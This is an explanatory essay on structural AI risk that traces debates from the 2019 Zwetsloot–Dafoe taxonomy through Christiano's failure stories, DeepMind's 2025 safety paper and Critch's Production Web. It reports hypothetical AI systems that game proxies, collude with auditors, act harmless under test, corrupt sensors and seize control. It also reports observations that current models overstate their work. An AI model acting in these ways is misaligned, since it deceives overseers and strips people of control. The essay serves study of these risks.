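# Structural AI risk between AI governance and technical alignment research

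## The 2019 taxonomy and the idea of slow failure

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises from incentives and competition among many actors, and that no single actor could prevent by behaving differently. The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea in February 2019 because they thought that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a good deal. The idea has since fit awkwardly between the work of researchers who build and test AI systems and that of researchers who study the institutions around them. Many small competitive decisions might gradually erode human control over the future, and either group could regard that problem as its own or leave it to the other.

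### Two research communities

Technical alignment research covers how to build, train and test AI systems so that they do what people intend, for example how to make a system accept correction from its operators. AI governance research covers the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. One governance question is what a regulator should demand of the company that trained that system.

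Both fields developed partly at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Researchers there studied how to isolate a powerful system, interrupt one safely and infer human values from human behaviour. In 2017 the institute started a Governance of AI Program under Dafoe. By its own account, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) replaced this programme in 2018, then left Oxford and became an independent non-profit in 2021.

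Technical and governance research overlapped before the organisations had separate names. Armstrong, one of the technical hires, wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) with Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It models a winner-takes-all contest in which AI developers come to favour speed over caution. This is a structural argument, though not labelled as one, and it appeared a year before the governance programme existed. The 2019 essay, however, came from the governance side. Dafoe directed GovAI, Zwetsloot was a Yale doctoral student affiliated with GovAI, and GovAI lists the essay among its research papers.

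### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the already standard division of AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as a forged video meant to disrupt an election or a bomb-carrying drone that finds its own target. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. People who worry about misuse discuss whether to review AI research before publication, while those who worry about accidents try to make systems interpretable, so that humans have some insight into how they work, and robust, so that they do not fail badly in new circumstances.

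Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both habits of thought stop at the last step of a causal chain. An analyst finds the person who abused the technology, or the system that malfunctioned, and recommends something aimed at that step, such as an ethics code for engineers or a punishment for the culprit. Often the chain is much longer and offers better places to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a general war. In this account, the railways contributed to the war even though nobody misused them and they worked as designed.

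Someone thinking about misuse asks what would have happened if a malicious person had had other motives or no access to the technology, while someone thinking about accidents asks the same about a more careful or competent engineer. In both cases, a change in one agent's behaviour would have significantly reduced the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it would not. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off, because the snow would still be there for the next skier if the one who triggered it had stayed home.

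This suggests a test, which is to ask whether the risk of a harm would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently. If it would, analysis should focus on the incentives and constraints that all the actors face, which social scientists call structure.

AI and structure influence each other. AI can change people's circumstances so that even competent, well-meaning decision-makers feel pressure to make harmful or risky choices. The essay's most developed example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps a state track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival may fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system was used in the war itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to cyber conflict, where better offensive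 tools give states more reason to break into each other's networks early. They also give economic examples, in which AI could lead to monopoly if it favours large companies, to job loss if it makes replacing workers more attractive, and to the erosion of privacy if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

Existing structures also shape how people build and deploy AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carried serious accident risks, but he expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by fighting at machine speed. A government can regulate firms that cut corners under this sort of competitive pressure, but no comparable authority can regulate governments.

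### The Uber crash from three perspectives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of how structure affects AI is a car crash. Investigators have since established much more about the crash than anyone outside Uber could have known in February 2019.

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Commentators first blamed brittle machine vision. In May, Fortune (2018) reported preliminary federal findings that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and that Uber had disabled the automatic emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had disabled it because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time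 when staff in the self-driving unit felt they had to impress a new chief executive who might close it.

Their account matches an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporter spoke to seven current and former employees and read internal emails. A product manager had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve on its own. They said they were doing this for safety, because such manoeuvres could be dangerous if other drivers were not paying attention. The motive given in the essay is therefore a plausible inference from the timing and from what employees said, but the documents do not establish it.

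The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, finished its inquiry nine months after the essay appeared. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes several failures that fit the technical sense of an accident. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at every switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking, to guard against false alarms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had been wrong to clear the vision system so quickly. The evidence better supports their view that a working emergency brake could have prevented the crash. In simulations, Volvo's factory-fitted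 emergency brake, which Uber had also disabled, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The misuse perspective is little help here because nobody meant to harm Herzberg. The person in the driver's seat was streaming a video on her phone, but that was negligence, and calling it misuse of AI would be a stretch.

A structural account of the crash needs to explain why so many protections were missing at once. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it log more miles with the same staff. Some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and companies across the industry judged progress by how far a car drove without human help. Arizona had almost no requirements for companies that tested with a person on board. The NTSB listed both Uber's poor safety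 culture and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors.

The test is whether changing one agent's behaviour would have removed the risk. For this particular crash, it probably would have. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond. Replacing the operator would not have removed the general risk of such a crash, because humans are very poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the new operator would have had the same job in the same car. Yet Uber, taken as one agent, could have removed much of that risk without anybody's cooperation. After the crash it put a second operator back in each car. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's brakes could stay on. Uber had disabled the brakes partly because the two sets of radars interfered with each other. The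 result of the test therefore depends on whether the "agent" is a driver, an engineer or a firm, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe are vague on this point. The crash is a good example of an accident with structural causes, but a weak example of a harm that no single actor could have prevented.

### Slow failure

Slow failure is a gradual, lasting loss of human control over the future through many small steps, without a decisive event. Five weeks after the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an influential account of it from the technical side, *What failure looks like* (2019). It describes two ways things could go wrong if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its user or operator wants.

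The argument in Part 1 of the post depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her, because doing that well requires understanding why one choice would lead to a better society. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between growing rich on paper and having real control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it speeds up progress toward easily measured goals far more than progress toward the others.

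In this scenario, institutions hand more and more work to AI systems that optimise proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Over time, improving the proxies stops serving the real goals. For example, a police force lowers the number of complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures, and a company makes its profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People notice, and for a while they improve the proxies or ban the worst abuses. But as the world becomes harder to understand, they hand this repair work to AI systems too, which again optimise something measurable. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over society's direction, and there may be no point at which everyone recognises that society has gone off course.

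Part 2 is about influence-seeking systems. Training searches through many possible patterns of behaviour for those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well too, because performing well leads people to trust it and use it more widely. Testing for good behaviour may not help, because such a system would have good reason to look harmless in the test. These systems would behave well until some shock, perhaps a war or a major cyberattack, left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano calls this going out with a bang, and part 1 going out with a whimper. The boundary between the two is blurred. He allows for a quiet version of part 2, in which military leaders one day issue an order and find that nobody carries it out, and he sees no clear distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never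 pursuing the proxy.

Slow failure here means part 1, which differs from part 2 in that it has no decisive event. The word "slow" can mislead. In the comments under his post, Christiano said that he expected very capable AI to speed everything up, so the period in which people lose control might look brief to an onlooker, with an outright takeover following perhaps a year or so later.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a broader version of the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does dependence on human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence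 ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and a firm that keeps humans closely in charge may lose to one that does not. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the others, since economic power buys political influence and shapes culture. None of this requires an AI system to seize power or a sudden jump in ability. Christiano's story begins with a failure to align AI systems with their designers' intentions, but Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning each system in this way would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

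The 2019 test gives a clearer answer for part 1 than for the Uber crash. If one company refuses to let AI systems pursue crude measures of success, its competitors carry on and take its customers. If a whole country slows down, Christiano expects it to fall behind rapidly in wealth and military strength. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives a smaller-scale example of a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm is doing harm. Dropping the algorithm would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and damage the chief's career, so the chief keeps it. In each case, one actor's restraint harms that actor and leaves the overall risk roughly unchanged.

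Competition may explain less of slow failure than this suggests. Clarke gives five reasons why a society might get stuck in part 1: the collective action problem just described, lobbying by people who profit, honest uncertainty about whether the situation is bad, dependence on AI systems that society can no longer do without, and resistance from the systems themselves. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that he expected people to get stuck mainly because of dependence and resistance. If Shah is right, competition explains how people would get into slow failure better than it explains why they could not get out.

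The test also shows only that restraint by one actor would not help. It does not rule out a technical solution, which matters for any division of labour. A cheap way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to measure would let every company and government keep up with its rivals without doing the damage, much as a change of radar frequency meant that Uber did not have to choose between its own system and Volvo's brakes.

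Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not apply their idea to humans losing control to AI systems. In their cases of nuclear instability, cyber conflict, monopoly and job loss, AI makes human affairs more dangerous or less fair, but humans still run them. The job loss case is close to the argument that Kulveit and colleagues make, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not make that argument in their 2019 essay.

### Structure as a perspective

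Clarke took that step in a later post with Jess Whittlestone, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They had noticed people using "structural risk" to mean rather different things. Drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot, they argue that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, not a fixed list of risks. The original essay had left some room for confusion because it uses "structural perspective" almost throughout but switches to "structural risks" in the closing paragraph.

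Clarke and Whittlestone keep the essay's two directions of influence as two loose groups of risks, both of which they expect to overlap with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash, in which they mistakenly say a passenger died, was an accident with structural causes. If researchers release language models because their careers reward publication, and someone else uses the models to spread falsehoods, that is misuse with structural causes. Part 1 of Christiano's post goes into the same group. In it, competent people with no bad intentions hand over control step by step because that is the only way to stay economically and militarily competitive.

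They add that part 1, unlike the Uber crash, is neither an accident nor misuse, because it requires neither incompetence nor malice. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe had defined accident risk by the behaviour of the system, and an AI system that hides crime when its makers wanted less crime is surely behaving in a way they did not intend. By that definition, part 1 is an accident as well as a risk with structural causes.

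The labels were hard to apply even in the simpler case. One commenter objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, arguing that the engineers had chosen to put looking good ahead of safety. The post's author replied that they had not called it simply an accident, since bad incentives were also among the causes. They added that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture, so sorting risks by whichever one "mostly" applies tends to confuse matters.

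On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. It makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much effort structural risk deserves relative to other kinds. For the risk in part 1 of Christiano's post, the other measures include better ways of telling an AI system what people want, which is a technical problem. If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, a risk with structural causes may also have causes that an engineer could remove, so nobody can simply assign "structural risk" to governance researchers or any other group.

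## The view that structural risk belongs with governance researchers

The argument for giving structural risk to governance researchers starts from the fact that making one AI system safer does not remove the pressure to take risks that many competitors share. The remedy has to change what many actors do at once, usually through norms, laws and treaties. Writing good ones takes knowledge of how states and firms behave, which social scientists have and most machine learning researchers lack. Technical teams, meanwhile, get the most done on problems they can solve in their own systems without waiting for others to agree.

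### Why structure resists individual effort

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Dafoe explained why one actor's efforts often achieve little. Before he worked on AI, he studied technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes history in ways people cannot easily choose to avoid. He argues that someone who pushes in one direction may meet resistance, sometimes equally strong, so history is not the sum of everyone's efforts. The German and Japanese economies, for example, recovered from the devastation of the Second World War in less than a decade and then returned to their earlier growth paths.

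Dafoe attributes much of this resistance to military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but once another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the other. His main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. It could do so only until stronger powers intervened. In 1853 an American fleet of steamships arrived to demand trade, and after some 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe admits that few cases are this clear-cut, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had given Japan more time than a country on the Asian steppe would have had.

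A country that kept people in charge of its economy while its rivals handed theirs to AI systems might be in much the same position. But the argument also counts against much governance work, because if competition can weaken one company's restraint, it can also weaken one country's regulations. Dafoe's theory therefore favours international agreements, which are the hardest kind to reach.

Dafoe applies the same reasoning to alignment research. An assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so companies would do some of this research anyway. Researchers motivated by safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He suggests the technique might have arrived about two years later without them. He still considers alignment research a very good investment, especially for problems the market would not solve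 in time, such as systems that hide their misalignment.

Even if alignment were completely solved, great powers with perfectly aligned AI systems could still go to war with each other. Dafoe contrasts this with a world that has solved only 90 per cent of alignment but can coordinate globally. People in that world could use AI only where it is safe. This is a strong reason to work on coordination, but people would need to know where the systems stop being trustworthy, and they would have to learn that by testing them.

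### What the 2019 essay recommended

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ended their essay with two recommendations, one of which was to bring more kinds of people into AI policy. People worried about misuse were learning from biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can do harm, while those worried about accidents were turning to machine learning scientists and engineers. Many projects also included ethicists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join these groups, because these scholars study wars, segregation and other bad outcomes that can happen without anyone wanting them. Few social scientists other than economists had given AI much attention.

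The other recommendation was to spend more time on collective norms and institutions. Many existing efforts focused on single companies or countries, which suits a problem like accidental bias in an algorithm but does little about risks that no one can reduce alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, through which even rival nations had contained the side effects of a technology.

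Neither recommendation moves work away from technical researchers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed that social scientists work closely with technical experts, partly because they would otherwise misjudge what AI systems can do and how that affects strategy. On the Uber crash, they acknowledged that more and better engineers might have helped, but said technical investment would not be enough by itself. They explained what social scientists would need to learn from engineers but gave engineers no structural problems of their own to work on, so a reader could easily conclude that the new work was for social scientists.

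### Google DeepMind's scope decision

In April 2025 a large technical team did set structural risk aside, and explained why. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that someone will build one by 2030. Rohin Shah, the first author, had commented on Clarke's account of slow failure five years earlier, and Dafoe is one of the 30 authors.

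They divide the risks into four areas.

| Risk area | Definition | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure | In scope |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A system gives answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny | In scope |
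| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | A system running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance | Out of scope, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm much less likely |
| Structural risks | Harm from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, which a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities | Out of scope, because each risk often needs its own approach and a developer has little power over the causes |

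Shah and colleagues split the 2019 category of accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Their definition of structural risk is recognisably the 2019 test, extended from people to AI systems, and they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe when they discuss it. Like the original, the extended test still allows for a technical remedy that every developer adopts.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out for two reasons. The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. The risks are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues later add that people may first need a political discussion to decide what would count as a solution, and that a single technical fix is unlikely to solve all or most of the problems.

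Their list of examples supports the first reason. It includes AI companions that distract people from real relationships, dictatorships that surveillance makes more stable, attacks that are easier to deny, and how to treat AI systems if they turn out to be conscious. These problems have little in common except that they fit nowhere else, so a research team could hardly have one plan for all of them. This is a reason against taking on the whole category, but a particular problem in it, such as the gradual loss of control, may still have a technical part.

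The second reason is weaker than it seems, because misuse has a collective side as well. Shah and colleagues point out that if one developer blocks dangerous uses and others do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. They keep misuse in scope anyway, presumably because a developer can take specific steps against it, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, restricting who may use it and protecting it from theft. The practical difference between misuse and structural risk is whether the team already has methods that fit into current AI development. For a company that may have only a few years, this is a sensible way to set priorities, but it is little evidence about which problems technical research could help with given more time.

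The paper calls governance "equally if not more important" than technical work, and warns that competition could start a race to the bottom on safety. It also predicts that alignment techniques will help indirectly with structural risks. If developers can train models towards arbitrary targets, governments can regulate models by "fuzzy specifications", which are requirements that nobody can reduce to an exact rule.

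Shah and colleagues leave structural risks for "future work" without saying who should do it. DeepMind had people who might take it up. By the time of his interview, Dafoe directed its frontier safety and governance team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives advice on norms and regulation, and tries to anticipate what more powerful AI will bring. His name is on both the 2019 essay and the 2025 paper, which shows that the idea moved with him from governance research into an AI company. His co-authorship of the 2025 paper is weak evidence that he wanted technical researchers to leave structural risk alone, since the paper has 29 other authors and doesn't list him as a core contributor.

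### Slow failure under DeepMind's definitions

Shah and colleagues class a gradual loss of control as a structural risk, citing Kulveit and colleagues. They say in a footnote that their definition of misalignment covers only part of what other researchers mean by alignment. Most failures of "multi-multi alignment", which concerns many AI systems serving many people, would be structural in their terms.

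Whether slow failure counts as misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which they use very broadly. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse, even if the system can't state those reasons. A bias picked up in training counts, and so does an honest but false belief that training rewarded.

Christiano's police force is a useful test case. Suppose a developer wants a system that reduces crime, trains it to lower the number of complaints, and finds that it has learned to hide them. The fault is in the training target and the developer would not endorse the result, so this is misalignment and in scope. Shah and colleagues call it specification gaming. In a similar scenario of theirs, a system that plans a new city fabricates polls and hides complaints so that officials adopt its design.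 Their proposed defences include scalable oversight (they call it "amplified oversight"), in which AI helps people judge work they cannot easily check themselves. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge.

Now suppose that the department knows complaints are a crude measure but orders a system that lowers them anyway, because the mayor compares police forces by that number. The system does what both the department and the developer intended, and neither meant to cause harm, so the case fits structural risk better than misalignment or misuse. The account by Kulveit and colleagues is even further from misalignment, because every system in it may be aligned. Shah and colleagues say that examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on given inputs, but that judging structural risk requires looking at the setting in which people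 use it. For example, examining one well-behaved model would not reveal that thousands of firms had stopped needing workers.

Part 1 of Christiano's post therefore falls on both sides of DeepMind's boundary. The failure to train systems on what people really want is in scope, but the competition that makes people use such systems regardless is out of scope. Shah and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that their four areas overlap and that a mixed case should usually get the remedies for each part. But a reader who sees only that they label gradual loss of control "structural" would miss how much of Christiano's version their technical programme covers.

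*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's summary of the paper, draws the boundary less carefully. It defines misalignment as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Under that definition, whether the system that lowers complaints to please the mayor is misaligned depends on whose intentions matter, because it follows the police department's intentions but frustrates the public's.

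Time is also a problem. Shah and colleagues say that the causes of structural harm extend over a long enough period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. Yet they also assume, for planning, that AI may speed up AI research so much that people have very little calendar time to notice and react to new problems. Christiano, too, thought that slow failure might look brief from outside. If they are right about the speed, institutions may not have enough time to counteract these causes.

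### Institutional remedies since 2025

Some later work from Google and DeepMind treats structural harms as policy questions. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported in September on the DeepMind Institute, a new forum for researchers inside and outside the company. One of its first essays, *Economic Policy for AGI* by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies for economic disruption. A DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures and favours a phased plan built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. Another essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that people must learn to govern. The Institute states that its pieces are not Google's official view,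 so they do not change the scope that Shah and colleagues set in 2025.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more general case for institutional remedies in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research non-profit called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to reform drug testing so that it is faster and still safe, whereas many people either trust superintelligence to remove the obstacle or are content to leave it in place.

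They take the same approach to risk. Alignment is "only one part" of the defences they want, and they call societal resilience the most neglected part. One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, even if a careful developer aligns its own models, society will still have to cope with everyone else's.

Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability, which is in tension with Dafoe's account of competition. Slow-moving institutions might give people time to notice that they were losing control, but they did not protect Tokugawa Japan from foreign military pressure. If firms or countries gain an advantage by removing human checks, others will come under pressure to do the same, and reform could mean removing the checks faster. How much institutions protect against slow failure therefore depends on how large a competitive disadvantage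 it is to keep people involved, which probably differs a good deal between, say, hospitals and armies.

### The tools that institutions would need

The main objection to leaving structural risk to governance researchers is that collective remedies may depend on tools that only technical researchers can build. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in their 2019 essay that a working norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish violations. Without monitoring, each party to an agreement has to trust its rivals. Regulation by fuzzy specification also depends on technical work. A law could require that a system never mislead customers, but if nobody knows how to train a system to comply, companies can only break the law or stop selling the system.

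Dafoe goes further and argues that AI could help people reach agreements in the first place. His examples in the 80,000 Hours interview include DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses a group's political views to draft a statement that its members can endorse. Dafoe says it found common ground better than the people DeepMind hired to do the same job. He also imagines two negotiators sealing their AI delegates in a box that lets out only a proposed deal, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets. These technical projects are aimed at a structural problem, so they have no obvious place in a strict division of labour.

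Defenders of the division can reply that most of the tools will be developed anyway. A company that learns to train models on vague goals for its own customers has also developed what regulators need, much as Shah and colleagues expect. Technical teams can then focus on misuse and misalignment, while governance researchers work out which rules to make with the results. Whatever tools are available, people will still have to decide what limits to set and persuade governments to respect them.

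This reply is good when a tool also improves somebody's product. It is much weaker for a method that lets rival companies check each other's compliance, or for a measure of how much influence people still have over an economy, because no customer is waiting to buy either. Dafoe advises safety researchers to look for work that the market would not do in time, and by that standard both belong on a technical agenda. Governance researchers can specify what such tools must do, but most cannot build them, so this division of labor works only if technical researchers treat building them as part of their job.

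## The view that slow failure is ordinary misalignment and already had technical owners

Some alignment researchers thought technical work could do far more than supply tools to institutions. In their view, people would gradually lose control because the individual AI systems they relied on did not do what their users wanted. Competition might explain why people used such systems anyway, but it would give them just as much reason to use better ones. If a company's rivals move too fast for human bookkeeping, it may use an AI system that makes its accounts look better than they are, but it would presumably prefer an equally fast system that kept accurate accounts. If so, everyone who works on intent alignment is working on slow failure, and the problem was already the responsibility of technical researchers before anyone called it structural.

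The main defenders of this view were Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, though some made stronger claims than others. Christiano thought that AI created or worsened many catastrophic risks besides failures of intent alignment, and claimed only that solving intent alignment would be enough to prevent scenarios in which automated companies gradually stop serving people. Shah thought that misaligned systems and failed coordination each made such scenarios much more plausible, so fixing either would do much to prevent them.

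### Why better measurement might not help

In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, Christiano described AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), he imagined a society that responds to this problem with very careful measurement but still loses control.

AI systems in the story run factories, invest savings and design weapons. Before long, people can't tell a good factory design from a bad one by studying it, so they train the systems on results, such as whether customers like the product or whether a city survives a war game. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report that doesn't reflect any actual revenue. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt its communications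 so that everything seems fine.

People fix these faults fairly easily. They penalise a system when anyone later uncovers a fraud, use the corrected figures when an audit proves wrong, and check messages from the city against satellite images. The systems learn that a high bank balance today is only a sign of what really counts, which includes whether anything looks suspicious next year. People then audit the auditors and back up each camera with a hundred others.

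But every repair only replaces one measure with a stricter one. A system trained like this aims for a state in which nobody ever finds anything wrong. That guarantees nothing is wrong only while people can check for themselves, and they become less able to as machines build the factories, the cameras and the accounting systems. Eventually the machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, which perfectly satisfies the standard they learned.

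This ending is more violent than that of part 1, but people lost control long before it. Christiano wrote that the ending would not surprise the experts. The experts had no method for building better sensors, because any new sensor had to do well on some measure they already had. The only solution was for people to recognise good new ideas about what to measure, and they were hopelessly slow at this compared with the machines.

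Institutions perform rather well in Christiano's story. Governments make drone attacks traceable to someone who will pay for the damage, and states sign treaties that evidently keep people alive. They can do this because none of it makes the United States much less competitive. The institutions eventually fail because they depend on the same measurements as everyone else, which counts against leaving slow failure to governance researchers alone. Competition also plays a part, since a country that switched off its machines before its rivals did would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier than in the story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better.

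When a reader asked in the comments what was misaligned, Christiano answered that every machine was. Each one searched for plans that people would judge good in hindsight, and none cared whether people got what they wanted. He gave the example of the AI watchdogs in the story, which frighten or reassure people depending on what people ask for. An aligned watchdog would explain to its users how someone might corrupt the sensors and advise them on how to prevent it. He denied that the harm came from well-meaning machines getting in one another's way, so he thought it made sense to work on the motives of the individual systems.

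### Scalable oversight

If people lose control because they can judge AI systems only by their results, one remedy is scalable oversight, which aims to use other AI systems to help people judge the work itself.

In debate, a method Christiano helped devise in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Suppose one system proposes a factory design too complicated for any engineer to assess. Its opponent earns a reward for persuading the judge that the design has a flaw, and might claim that the cooling will fail in hot weather. The first system disagrees, and the argument narrows to smaller claims, perhaps that a particular pump can move enough water, until it reaches one the judge can check. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards that system. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, the first system does best by proposing a design in which its opponent can't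 demonstrate any flaw.

AI-assisted critique is simpler. A model lists faults in a piece of work, and a person reads the list before scoring it. The main advantage of both methods over another hundred cameras, which only record what has already happened, is that the critic can improve along with the system it criticises.

Both methods assume that a critic can demonstrate a real flaw to a person more easily than an invented one. By the end of Christiano's story this is no longer true. Some AI auditors always report no problem, and more sceptical ones always report a problem but can never demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, so a judge who hears from both learns nothing. Debate could fail in the same way if the world became too complicated to break down into pieces that people can check, which is also when people would most need debate.

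Experience with AI systems in 2026 supports Christiano's diagnosis better than the remedy. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that current models often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They often seem to make sloppy work look good. He saw this mostly on tasks that were larger, harder, or difficult to check with a program. This is a small-scale example of the gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Greenblatt's report draws on his own experience rather than an experiment, and he acknowledged that many people, especially at AI companies, consider current systems well aligned.

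A second assessment from that spring, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the problems that researchers have not fully solved. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend, as the factory did with its auditors. Scalable oversight had technical owners by then, including Google DeepMind, but they had not yet solved this part of slow failure.

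The same assessment calls for alignment research to cover the monitoring and alignment of vast numbers of agents, not just one model in one conversation. That raises the harder question for Christiano's view of whether a group of AI systems could do great harm even if each served its own user well.

### Critch's Production Web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to describe such a case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), about a week before Christiano posted his story. "Multipolar" here means that many powerful actors share the world and none dominates it.

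In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, property and energy begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a self-sufficient network that Critch calls the Production Web. Their human workers retire on generous terms. Goods become extremely cheap, so nobody can show a court that the companies have done any harm. Even board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Their production gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

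Critch told the story several times and changed who does what, but all the versions end in roughly the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others have to follow or lose importance. A much faster version starts with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency.

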